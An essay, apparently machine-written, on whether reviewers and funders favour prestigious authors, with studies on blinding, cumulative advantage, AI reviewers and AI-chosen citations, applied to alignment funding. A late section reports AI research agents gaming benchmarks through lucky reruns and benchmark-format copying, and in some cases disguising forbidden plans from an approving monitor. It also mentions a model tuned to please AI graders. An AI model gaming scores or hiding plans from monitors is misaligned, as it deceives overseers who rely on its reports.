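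In a newer experiment, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues also had every submission reviewed both with and without author names. Across 530 submissions to an academic conference, reviewers who saw the names favoured papers with more senior co-authors. Only 40 per cent of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems. Names explain only part of that gap, since two NeurIPS committees working under identical rules agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted.

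Results from other fields are mixed. *The present and future of peer review* describes reviewing biases as highly dependent on context, and cites a medical conference where single-blind review favoured prestigious institutions in English-speaking countries. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports the finding in its title and also describes an experiment in which 899 American professors of public health each rated four abstracts, some of which the researchers had reattributed from a low-income to a high-income country. The change made the professors more likely to recommend one of the four to a colleague. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and the professors' ratings of the evidence showed no sign of bias.

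### Comparing papers whose authors reviewers could look up

Experiments need the organisers' cooperation, but anyone can analyse public records. The simplest approach is to compare conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers with those that don't. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and finds that people new to a conference contribute a smaller share of its papers when reviewers see names. The comparison adjusts for each conference's size, age and reputation, but it cannot account for every other reason a close-knit community might both keep names visible and attract few outsiders.

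Preprints let reviewers find out who wrote a paper, so papers with and without them can be compared within one conference. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, used this comparison to study more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. They called a paper open if a preprint appeared before reviewing began on 10 October 2025, and blind if none appeared before the decisions in January. They excluded papers whose preprints appeared in between.

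They then placed authors' institutions in ten tiers, using a world ranking for universities and an AI model for companies, and measured how much a paper's average rating rose with each tier. Authors at better institutions may write better papers, so some rise is likely even among blind papers. If visible names affect ratings, the rise should be steeper among open papers. The table gives the rise per tier in points on ICLR's scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in steps of two. The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

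| Whose institution counts | Rise per tier, blind | Rise per tier, open | Extra rise from bottom to top tier | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author's | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.06 | 0.306 |
| Most prestigious author's | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.14 | 0.041 |
| Average of all authors' | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.19 | 0.008 |

Even the largest figure, an extra 0.19, is small. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, so a paper's average rises by about 0.5 if one reviewer raises their score by a single step. One reviewer doing that for roughly one paper in three would produce the extra 0.19. Visibility accounts for at most 30 per cent of the top institutions' advantage among open papers, compared with two thirds or more of the chairs' advantage at the IETF. One likely reason is that ICLR assigns reviewers to papers and expects a review, while an IETF member could ignore a proposal from a stranger.

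Prestige made the most difference near the acceptance line. Among open papers, each step up in the tier of the most prestigious author's institution raised the chance of an average rating of at least 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points, but raised the chance of reaching 2.0 or 7.0 by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Reviewers may rely on names when they are undecided, but prestige could also add the same small amount to every rating. Because most papers have ratings near the middle of the scale, that would carry more of them past 4.5 than past 7.0. In either case, prestige can change the outcome for a borderline paper but seldom matters for a very good or very bad one.

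Preprint timing imperfectly separates papers whose authors were known to reviewers from the rest. Authors choose whether to post early, and those who did came from universities with an average rank of 343, compared with 427 for those who didn't. If prestigious groups post their strongest work early and hold back the rest, ratings will rise more steeply with prestige among papers posted early, even if no reviewer looks up the authors. Zhao and colleagues therefore call their estimate an upper bound.

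The estimate could also be too low. Many reviewers of open papers probably never searched for the authors. If only half did, the effect on those who knew would be about twice the average. Some reviewers of blind papers may also have known who the authors were. In November 2025, while ICLR was still reviewing, a software fault at OpenReview, the site that handles its submissions, exposed authors' and reviewers' identities. Both problems would shrink the measured difference between open and blind papers.

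An earlier study of the same conference found no sign that prestigious authors gain more from posting early. In *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) matched 1,486 ICLR papers from 2018 to 2022 that had early preprints with papers that had none but were similar in authors, institutions, topic and length. The papers posted early were about 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted, but they also received about twice as many citations in their first three years, which suggests that they were better papers.

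To correct for this, Elazar and colleagues used citations as a check on quality. If early papers are 10 points likelier to be accepted and 8 points likelier to become highly cited, they attribute only the remaining 2 points to posting early. They tried nine definitions of "highly cited". With seven of them, the estimated effect of posting early was below 4 points, and with four it was not distinguishable from zero. The method assumes that posting early does not itself increase citations within a fixed period after release. If it does, the method underestimates the effect of posting early on acceptance.

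Before that correction, posting early was associated with a gain of 2.4 points for authors from the top ten institutions and about 12 points for those from lower-ranked ones, the opposite of what prestige bias would produce. The margins of error were wide enough that all the groups could have gained equally, and too wide to rule out an effect as small as the one in 2026. Converting Zhao and colleagues' ratings into chances of acceptance gives a difference of very roughly 5 points between the top and bottom tiers. With three groups of about 500 pairs each, Elazar and colleagues could not have reliably detected a difference between two groups smaller than about 12 points.

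The two studies are therefore compatible, and both suggest that an author's prestige helps a paper little when reviewers have to look up the author and must read the paper regardless. In January 2024 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which publishes conference papers, dropped its restriction on posting preprints around the time of submission, though Elazar and colleagues do not know whether their work influenced the decision.

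Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that hiding names reduced the advantage of prestigious authors less than supporters of the practice might hope, and that reviewers of the same paper disagreed more. Shared favouritism raises agreement, so if agreement falls after a venue starts hiding names, organisers should not conclude that reviewers have become less careful.

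### Testing AI reviewers

An AI model is much easier to test because it can rate the same paper repeatedly with no memory of earlier ratings. Zhao and colleagues gave 600 of the ICLR submissions to five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model rated every paper four times, once with no information about the author and three times with a line describing the author's standing. The low description was a less established researcher with few publications, and the high one was a well-known senior researcher with more than 100,000 citations. The descriptions included no real names.

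All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol, four of the five, rated the same paper higher when the author was described as eminent, by between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Claude Opus 5 raised its rating by 0.5. The size of the average effect is uncertain because the study gives two figures for what appears to be the same setting, 0.32 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another.

Across the five models, the gap shrank only slightly when they read more of the paper, from 0.39 points with the abstract alone to 0.32 with either the abstract and introduction or the whole paper. The models either learned little from the extra pages or failed to shift weight from the name to the text, which the weighting formula would require. Their ratings correlated at only about 0.35 with those of the human reviewers.

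Zhao and colleagues treat the AI results as support for their findings about people, but the inference is weak, because a model's response to a blunt sentence about citations is little evidence of what a human reviewer does after finding a preprint. The results are better evidence about the models themselves. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in *When AI reviews science*, which tested two AI reviewers on submissions to ICLR 2025. The models gave higher scores to well-known institutions than to unknown ones, and lower scores to cautious writing. A fund that used such a model to cope with overload could give names more influence even if none of its staff gave them more weight.

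### How many submissions a test needs

Anyone who runs a venue or a fund will want to know whether their own reviewers favour known authors. The obvious test is to hide the names on a random half of known authors' submissions and compare the acceptance rates. Suppose the rates are *p*₁ with names hidden and *p*₂ with names shown. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each half, or arm, of the test needs about

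*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

submissions. The 7.85 comes from the two error rates, as (1.96 + 0.84)². Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of submissions.

| Change to detect | Submissions needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 25% to 30% accepted | 1,250 |
| 7.5% to 10% accepted | 2,000 |
| 7.5% to 13.5% accepted | 400 |
| 48% to 23% rejected (no name to Smith's) | 54 |

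A large conference has enough submissions for the test in the first row. A fund the size of the Alignment Project, with 800 applications and a success rate of 7.5 per cent, could put 400 applications in each arm. It could then reliably detect the effect of an applicant's name only if the name raised the success rate to about 13.5 per cent, nearly double. A rise from 7.5 to 10 per cent would be a serious advantage for known applicants, but the fund would probably miss it.

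Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that all 800 applicants are well known. If only a quarter are, each arm has 100 applications, and the success rate would have to reach about 21 per cent. Most selectors of alignment work handle fewer applications than this, so they can conclude very little from finding no significant bias in a single round.

Comparing scores takes far fewer applications than comparing decisions, because a score carries more information than a yes or no. The fund would have two people score each known applicant's proposal, and only one of them would see the name. If their scores are correlated at 0.37, as at the web search conference, about 250 proposals would be enough to detect a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation. Where one reader's score settles the decision, a shift of that size would raise a success rate of 7.5 per cent to about 10.7 per cent. Detecting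 it from decisions alone would take about 1,230 proposals in each arm. Some unknown applicants' proposals should be scored in the same way, in case people who see names are more generous to everyone.

The main difficulty is hiding who wrote each proposal. Researchers often propose to continue their own earlier work, and in a small field an experienced reader may recognise the author from the plan. The fund should ask the readers who see no name to guess whose proposal it is. If they are often right, the test will understate the effect of names.

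## Checking whether early recognition becomes a lasting advantage

Suppose a reviewer approves a weak paper because its author is famous. The author gains one publication, but the bias entrenches them only if that publication helps them get favorable decisions later and keeps doing so over time.

### How one success feeds the next

In the usual account, early recognition leads to more recognition. Readers open a paper because they know the author's name, and some of them cite it. Funders and employers use citation counts to decide whom to support. The money pays for students and computing power, which let the author run more experiments and publish more papers, so more readers see the name.

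Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, distinguish two ways that standing helps a scientist in Merton's account. It changes how people see the scientist's work, and it brings resources that make the work better. Hiding authors' names prevents the first but not the second, because a group with more computing power may write papers that an unbiased reader would rightly prefer.

Merton also used the "41st chair" to explain how a tiny difference can start the process. The French Academy has 40 seats, so the person who would have been its 41st member gets none of the honour, however close the choice was. The same happens to whoever falls just below the cutoff in every grant round and conference.

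An early lead grows or shrinks depending on how much of it carries over to the next contest. If half carries over each time, a lead of 1 shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and the early luck soon stops mattering. If each success instead increases the lead by a fifth, it grows to 1.2, then 1.44, then 1.73.

In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price expressed cumulative advantage as a mathematical rule for citations. In its simplest form, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to one plus the number it already has. Adding one means that papers with no citations can still receive their first.

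Suppose a paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to its current citations plus one. Two equally good papers with no citations then have an even chance of getting the first. The paper that gets it has a two-thirds chance of getting the second, and if it does, a three-quarters chance of getting the third. After ten citations, every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely. One of the papers will have at least eight of the ten in 55 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent if each citation were a coin toss. In the long run, the paper that got the first citation ends up ahead three times out of four, and anyone looking at the totals would assume it was better.

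Real citation counts are about as lopsided as this rule implies, but they would also be lopsided if a few papers were much better than the rest and readers kept noticing. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to repeat the process several times from the same starting point or compare people who were equally good before one of them got lucky.

### Running the same market eight times

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors in their world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the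 same songs and no downloads, so the experimenters could see whether the same songs became popular in each.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among visitors who chose independently, and the most popular songs differed from world to world. In a second experiment, the team listed songs by popularity instead of scattering them over a grid, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

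In a later experiment with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts showed visitors false counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity (*Leading the Herd Astray*). For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

These experiments show that a visible download count can produce winners by luck. Forums that sort posts by votes and search engines that sort papers by citations give readers much the same cue. The experiments are weaker evidence about entrenchment, because downloading a bad song takes a few seconds and does no harm, whereas a researcher who builds on a bad paper loses months and so has good reason to check it. No band returned with a second song, so the experiments also could not test whether a lucky success helps the next one.

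### What an honour adds to papers already written

Azoulay and colleagues looked for the effect of reputation among working scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation, appoints biomedical researchers as "investigators", a great honour that comes with a large budget. To exclude the effect of the money, the team studied only papers the scientists had published before their appointment. They paired each paper with one by a scientist who had won a respected early-career prize but not the appointment. The papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, and had about the same number of authors and almost identical citation records. The team found 3,636 pairs.

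If reputation changes how people see existing work, citations to the new investigators' earlier papers should have risen after the appointment. On average they rose slightly in the first year, and the gain then shrank. Papers that were two or more years old gained almost nothing. Only papers from the year before the appointment gained clearly, with about three extra citations in the first year and 24 over ten years. The average matched paper received 68 citations, and the ten-year gain would lift a typical paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

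Azoulay and colleagues call this effect relatively small, though 24 extra citations on a base of 68 is more than a third. Once other researchers have had two years to form a view of a paper, an honour for its author hardly changes how often they cite it.

The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals as for those in leading ones. It was also larger for papers on new topics and papers that drew on several fields, where readers had less information to judge by. These exceptions matter more for alignment because conceptual alignment work has most of these features. It is new, often appears outside journals and leaves experts disagreeing for years.

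The gain from an honour was smaller for scientists who were already eminent, which works against runaway advantage. But it also means that being selected widens gaps most among newcomers.

Two features of the design probably make the estimate too low. The comparison scientists had also won prizes, so the study compares well-known people with slightly better-known ones. It also deliberately excludes the effect of the award's funding. A simpler comparison, of papers that similar scientists wrote after the appointment, gave the investigators a larger and more lasting lead. More than a third of that lead disappeared when the team compared only papers in the same journal, which suggests that much of the apparent effect of reputation is better work, some of it paid for by the award.

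### Just above and just below a funding line

Money may sustain an early advantage better than fame does. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) tested this using the Dutch research council's €250,000 early-career grants. The council ranked applicants, who were recent PhDs, and funded everyone above a cutoff. The researchers compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each contest with the two highest-ranked losers, whose scores were nearly identical.

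| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After four years the narrow winners had collected about €40,000 more in other grants than the narrow losers, and after eight years about €180,000 more, without counting the first grant. The gap accounted for 40 per cent of the difference between the best and worst applicants' later funding. The yearly advantage may not have grown, because a cumulative total can widen even if the yearly advantage stays the same, and mid-career grants are large and come later. But the advantage lasted at least eight years, much longer than the effect of the Howard Hughes appointment on most papers.

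Bol and colleagues found no jump at the funding cutoff in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two, so the winners did not pull ahead by publishing more. Part of the gap arose because losers were less likely to apply again, though they had not left academia or moved abroad more often than the winners.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much discouragement from applying mattered. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, 44 per cent of narrow winners succeeded (26 out of 59), against 25 per cent of narrow losers (10 out of 40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about 15 per cent of them would have won a grant instead of 10 per cent. By this estimate, discouragement explains about 5 points of the 16-point gap, and the winners' higher success rate explains the rest. Equalising success rates before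 application rates would instead attribute about half the gap to discouragement. Winners may have succeeded more often because the first grant impressed committees or because it gave winners time to write better proposals.

The Dutch result looks unusually strong. In pooled records from 14 programmes at six other funders in Europe and North America, about 20 per cent of people who narrowly won early funding later won further funding, compared with 18 per cent of those who narrowly missed it. Chance could explain a difference that small. Across all applicants, early winners were again more likely to reapply, but reviewers scored them no higher than people of similar quality who had lost. There is therefore better evidence that losing discourages people from reapplying than that reviewers favour earlier winners.

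An overloaded fund can create this problem even without bias. If it rejects good newcomers at random and they give up, the established researchers who keep applying will come to dominate the applicant pool. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that those just below the cutoff know it is worth applying again.

### What happens to attention when a field grows

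None of these studies varied the amount of work that people had to choose from. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) comes closest. It divides 90.6 million papers from 1960 to 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, into 241 subjects and compares years when few papers were published in a subject with years when many were. Electrical and electronic engineering, the largest subject, shows the pattern.

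| Papers published in the year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | To the top 1% | To the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The leading papers also became harder to displace as subjects grew. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject every year. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 when a subject published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it published 100,000. In the largest subjects, the most-cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 per cent received about 17 per cent fewer.

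New papers in large subjects could still become prominent, but those that didn't attract attention at once seldom gained it later. A paper that eventually reached the top 0.1 per cent typically took nine years to get there in a subject with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a subject with 100,000.

The team also used a disruption score, which is positive when later authors tend to cite a paper without citing the older work it built on. About 49 per cent of papers had a positive score in subjects with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13 per cent in subjects with 100,000.

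Price's rule cannot explain these results by itself. Suppose ten classic papers have 99 citations each, for a combined weight of 1,000. If 100 new papers appear, each with a weight of 1, there is a 91 per cent chance that the next citation goes to one of the classics. If 1,000 new papers appear, the chance falls to 50 per cent. Under this rule, a flood of new work should at first take attention away from the classics.

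Chu and Evans propose two further mechanisms. First, readers who cannot consider every new paper on its merits classify it by how it relates to papers they already know, and authors learn to tie their work to those papers so that reviewers will understand it. Second, a new idea needs time to pass from reader to reader, and it has less chance to spread when many others arrive soon after it. Chu and Evans compare this to grains falling on a sandpile. When grains fall slowly, one can set off a slide across the whole pile, but when they fall fast, many small slides interrupt each other and none spreads far.

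This is the best large-scale evidence that overload favours what is established. Its main weakness is that fields grow as they age, and an old field may have settled on its classics for good reasons. In the paper's *Supplementary Information*, Chu and Evans try to separate size from time by adjusting for subject and calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers then raises the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply a rise of about 0.25, so roughly a third of the raw pattern remains after these adjustments.

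Comparing the same author's citations over time is more persuasive. When electrical engineering was ten times larger, an author's citations were about 2 percentage points more likely to go to the top 1 per cent of papers. The size of the field when the author started out mattered far less than its size at the time of writing. Experienced researchers also turned to the classics when there was more to read, so a new generation with different habits cannot be the whole explanation. Chu and Evans still cannot rule out that some of the change happened because fields matured.

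The second weakness matters more here, because Chu and Evans tracked papers rather than people. A field could keep citing the same 50 papers while its leading researchers changed completely. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a way of measuring protein. It has led the list every year since 1982, but a young biologist loses nothing by citing it. Chu and Evans did not measure whether researchers who wrote classic papers win more grants or publish more easily.

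### Whether AI concentrates attention or spreads it

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, report a similar narrowing among scientists who use AI. They searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI methods, mostly older kinds of machine learning. When mapped by topic, these papers covered 4.63 per cent less ground than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite each other, a sign that many researchers were working on the same problems without building on one another's work. Citations were also more unequal among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 against 0.690 for other papers (0 means all papers get the same number of citations, and 1 means one paper gets them all).

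Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Much of this difference may come from the comparison itself, because Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had published an AI paper as an AI user, and scientists who publish more have more chances to do that. The team also found an advantage among scientists with similar early careers, but says it cannot fully establish cause.

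Their figures on teams bear more directly on newcomers. Teams that used AI had 31 per cent fewer junior scientists than other teams, but only 11 per cent fewer established ones. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project 1.37 years sooner. AI may therefore leave fewer places for beginners while speeding up the careers of those who find one. If agents take over the experiments that juniors used to run, newcomers could lose some of the usual routes into alignment research, even if evaluators don't favour well-known authors.

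*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture, reporting that research using AI is more cited and, by two measures, more novel, particularly where scientists adapt AI to the problems of their own field. The two findings can both be true, since each paper may combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a group concentrate on fewer topics. Both studies are observational, and Hao and colleagues left out computer science, which includes most alignment research.

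Language models could affect attention more directly by choosing what to cite. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing, removed each sentence that contained a citation, and asked six models to write a replacement with the same number of references. When the models cited work to support a claim, they chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones human authors chose. The models were also less critical, using between 11 and 17 per cent of their citations to contrast or dispute earlier work, compared with 19 per cent for people.

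But the models were much less likely to cite the author's own work or that of a direct collaborator. Human authors did so in 7 to 10 per cent of cases where the team could trace the connection, and the models in at most 1.6 per cent. This difference could help outsiders in a small field where a few groups mostly cite each other, though the models could still send everyone to the same famous papers.

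The preference for famous papers may come partly from memory. The models had to name references without looking them up, and many of their references did not match any real paper. A model is more likely to remember a paper that thousands of others mention. Jiangen He's *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models also favoured highly cited work and prestigious venues. Those models chose more recent papers than people did, whereas Liu and colleagues found that models chose older ones. The preference for well-known work is therefore more consistent than the preference for old work.

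In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep models from relying on memory or fame when choosing what to cite. They gave 11 models the real titles and abstracts of 30 papers at a time, drawn at random from a set of 120, with invented authors, shuffled dates and no citation counts. Each model had to write a short review or position piece citing at most ten of them. If the models had picked at random, the 12 most-cited papers would have received 15.6 per cent of all citations. They received between 23.3 and 30.2 per cent. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although it saw each one about 30 times.

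Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic largely agreed on which papers to favour, so using several would not solve the problem. Even the best mixture kept 55 per cent of the excess concentration. When eight human experts chose from the same lists, their combined choices looked almost random. But one expert did 41 of the 53 lists, and careless choosing could produce a random-looking pattern as easily as open-mindedness could. Nobody checked whether the papers the models preferred were better.

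The team then let AI-written papers accumulate in the pool. After 11 rounds, the 120 original papers made up 8 per cent of the pool but received 15.6 per cent of the citations. They had lost most of their total share, but each was more likely to be chosen when shown to a model. Early papers can therefore keep an advantage as AI-written work accumulates, even when the model choosing between papers isn't given their authors or dates.

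Kusumegi and colleagues, however, found that people who adopted AI by mid-2024 cited slightly newer work that was no better known than what they had cited before. Those people still chose their own references, with AI helping them to search and write. The experiments with models show what happens when nobody corrects the model's choices, so they become more relevant as agents write more of a paper alone.

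### What carries over to alignment

Alignment is far smaller than the fields in which Chu and Evans found the strongest effects. If AI raised the field's output from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year, their adjusted estimate implies that the list of leading papers would become only modestly more stable. But many alignment papers also compete for readers within machine learning, which is already one of the largest fields in science.

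Because alignment is a young field, most of the researchers who wrote its best-known papers are still working, and some lead laboratories or advise funders. Attention to an old paper can bring its author money and staff, which the 1976 protein paper no longer does for anyone. But a result about 2023 models may not hold for 2026 models, so old papers may lose their value faster than in biology. No study has measured which of these effects matters more.

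Each funding decision probably matters more when there are few funders. The Dutch council dominated funding for young scientists in its country, which may be one reason its near misses did so much worse than those elsewhere. AISI's applicants had no second round to enter. The narrow losers in Bol and colleagues' study mostly stayed in academia, but someone rejected by an alignment fund can usually find a well-paid job in another part of machine learning, and may not come back. Fellowships, laboratories and forums offer other routes, provided that the people who run them do not all base their choices on the same early decisions.

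Of the resources that recognition can bring, computing power could do the most to create a lasting advantage. Large experiments still need a grant or an employer, and a researcher could use one award of computing power to produce the results that win the next. The Howard Hughes study left out the effect of resources, and the Dutch study found no gain in output from a first grant. Neither provides much evidence about research in which the budget limits the size of the experiment.

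A fund can run the Dutch test by keeping the scores of applicants near its funding cutoff and following their careers, but few alignment funds are large enough to do this alone. Detecting a difference as large as 10 versus 26 per cent would take about 87 people on each side of the cutoff, and AISI turned down only 41 at its final stage. Detecting 18 versus 20 per cent would take about 6,000 on each side. Several funders would have to pool their records. They could start by counting how many of the people they narrowly rejected ever applied for alignment funding again, which each funder can already do.

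## Sorting alignment results by how far they can be checked without trusting the author

How much an early lead helps an established author depends partly on whether other people can check the author's next result themselves. Some alignment results come with a score, some come from experiments that anyone with the equipment can repeat, and some are plans or arguments that people can only read and discuss. Carlsmith sorts research fields in much the same way and finds all three kinds of work within alignment.

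| Kind of work | Examples | What other people can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | A training method that makes a model less deceptive on a benchmark; a theorem with a machine-checked proof | The score or the proof | That the benchmark or theorem captures what matters |
| Repeatable | An experiment on whether models behave differently under test | Whether the result appears again | That the experiment measures what its author says it does |
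| Hard to check | A research proposal, an argument about future threats, an overall assessment of a system's safety | Whether the reasoning persuades them | Much of the author's judgement |

### Scores that can replace a name

Chen and colleagues gave their AI agents only problems that could be scored. They chose ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, and the agents tried to train each one out of a small open model. The faults were sycophancy, deception, power-seeking, social bias, leaking private information, making claims that a source does not support, hiding uncertainty, obeying disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

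For each fault, the team picked three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The team combined the fractions from the three benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, its ordinary average is 0.33 but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not win by doing well on only some of the benchmarks.

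The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions, and the team hid one more benchmark per fault from them entirely. On the hidden benchmark, the top-ranked method improved on the original model for all ten faults. The team then applied the leading method that did best there to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. It also had another AI model write new conversations to provoke each fault, and the trained models did better in nearly all of them. These conversations are the stricter test because they played no part in choosing the method. When agents worked on a single benchmark, their methods did not carry over to other tests.

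The 28 researchers who supplied the human ideas had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Chen and colleagues also found no difference in results between 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Experience is much of what a researcher's name usually signals, and it added little here, though researchers at leading laboratories might have had better ideas. An evaluator could therefore choose among these methods almost as well without knowing who proposed them.

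That holds only as far as the score is sound. The team disqualified any method that clearly harmed a model's general abilities, but its tests of 200 to 300 questions could detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points or more. Instruction-following fell under all ten methods the team reported, by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them, and all ten passed. If the training had no effect on this ability, ten falls out of ten would happen about once in a thousand times. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged, which someone who saw only a leaderboard would miss.

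Agents can also cheat. Automated monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent). In 26 cases an agent reran the same model hoping for a luckier score, in ten it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved its code. A few cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the fault it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

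The true number could be higher, because the monitor that confirmed the cheating ran on the same model as the agents and may miss the same things they do. The agents also did not try hard to avoid detection. Other models may be better at pleasing a grader. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

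A proof checker is harder to fool than a benchmark, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. But it confirms only that a theorem follows from its premises. Carlsmith observes that much of the value of formal alignment work is supposed to come from its definitions. If a theorem shows that a system is "honest" under some formal definition, people still have to decide whether that definition matches what they mean by honesty.

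### What a replication can settle

Many alignment experiments have no agreed score, but other people can rerun them. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about judging such work, because the natural sciences have a good record of judging similar work. Bowkis and colleagues point out that repeated testing corrects mistakes well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology.

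AI makes replication easier. A monitor in Chen and colleagues' system rejected any method whose short paper omitted a detail needed to reproduce it, and each method took only about half an hour to train on one graphics processor. Access to the artifacts behind a paper, such as its code, also helps reviewers find problems. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports three kinds of failure that were revealed when reviewers had this access, and concludes that an AI reviewer alone cannot be trusted to judge AI-written papers.

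Replication can also give a group's reputation a sounder basis. Suppose a fifth of a group's results would fail if someone else reran them. A sceptic who reruns five at random has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, and rerunning ten raises that to 89 per cent. The group would have only about a 1 in 87 chance of getting through 20 reruns without a failure. An evaluator who trusts a group because it has done so is relying on tests of its work rather than on its fame.

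But a result can replicate and still mean something other than its author thinks. One reader of Carlsmith's essay gave an example from neuroscience. Published figures for how quickly certain chemical messengers are reabsorbed differ about tenfold, from 1 to 10 milliseconds. The reader expects both measurements to hold up if repeated, and attributes the difference to one of them measuring something other than reabsorption, a possibility someone has to think of before anyone can test it.

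The same thing could easily happen in alignment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that tests whether a model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal, and stores the test in a file with "scheming" in its name. The filename may reveal the test to the model and lead it to behave well. Anyone who reran the agent's code would get the same misleading result, because the filename would be unchanged.

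### How often experts agree about proposals

A research proposal has no result to replicate, so evaluators must predict what the work will achieve. Baig and colleagues measured how much experienced people agree when they judge proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of the researchers rated each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. The raters then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

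The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers from the other pair. Guessing would match 50 per cent of the time.

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final benchmark | 77% |

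Discussion did not help overall. Agreement rose clearly above chance only when researchers had talked and then reported strong confidence, which happened in 65 of the 353 comparisons, or 18 per cent. To build the TASTE benchmark, the team kept pairs that one researcher had rated at least two points apart with strong confidence, so the 77 per cent describes unusually clear cases. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues reported 83 per cent agreement. Agreement on a funder's pile of applications would be closer to the 53 per cent.

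If scores are roughly normally distributed, 53 per cent agreement on pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 between two readers' scores, lower than the 0.19 that Arbuzov and colleagues estimated for ICLR's 2027 reviews. By the weighting formula, a reader this unreliable should give their own reading about a tenth of the weight and the rest to what they already knew, including the author's name. The correlation would probably be higher in a real grant round, because one AI system wrote all the proposals here and had already discarded its weaker ones, so they differed less in quality than ordinary applications do.

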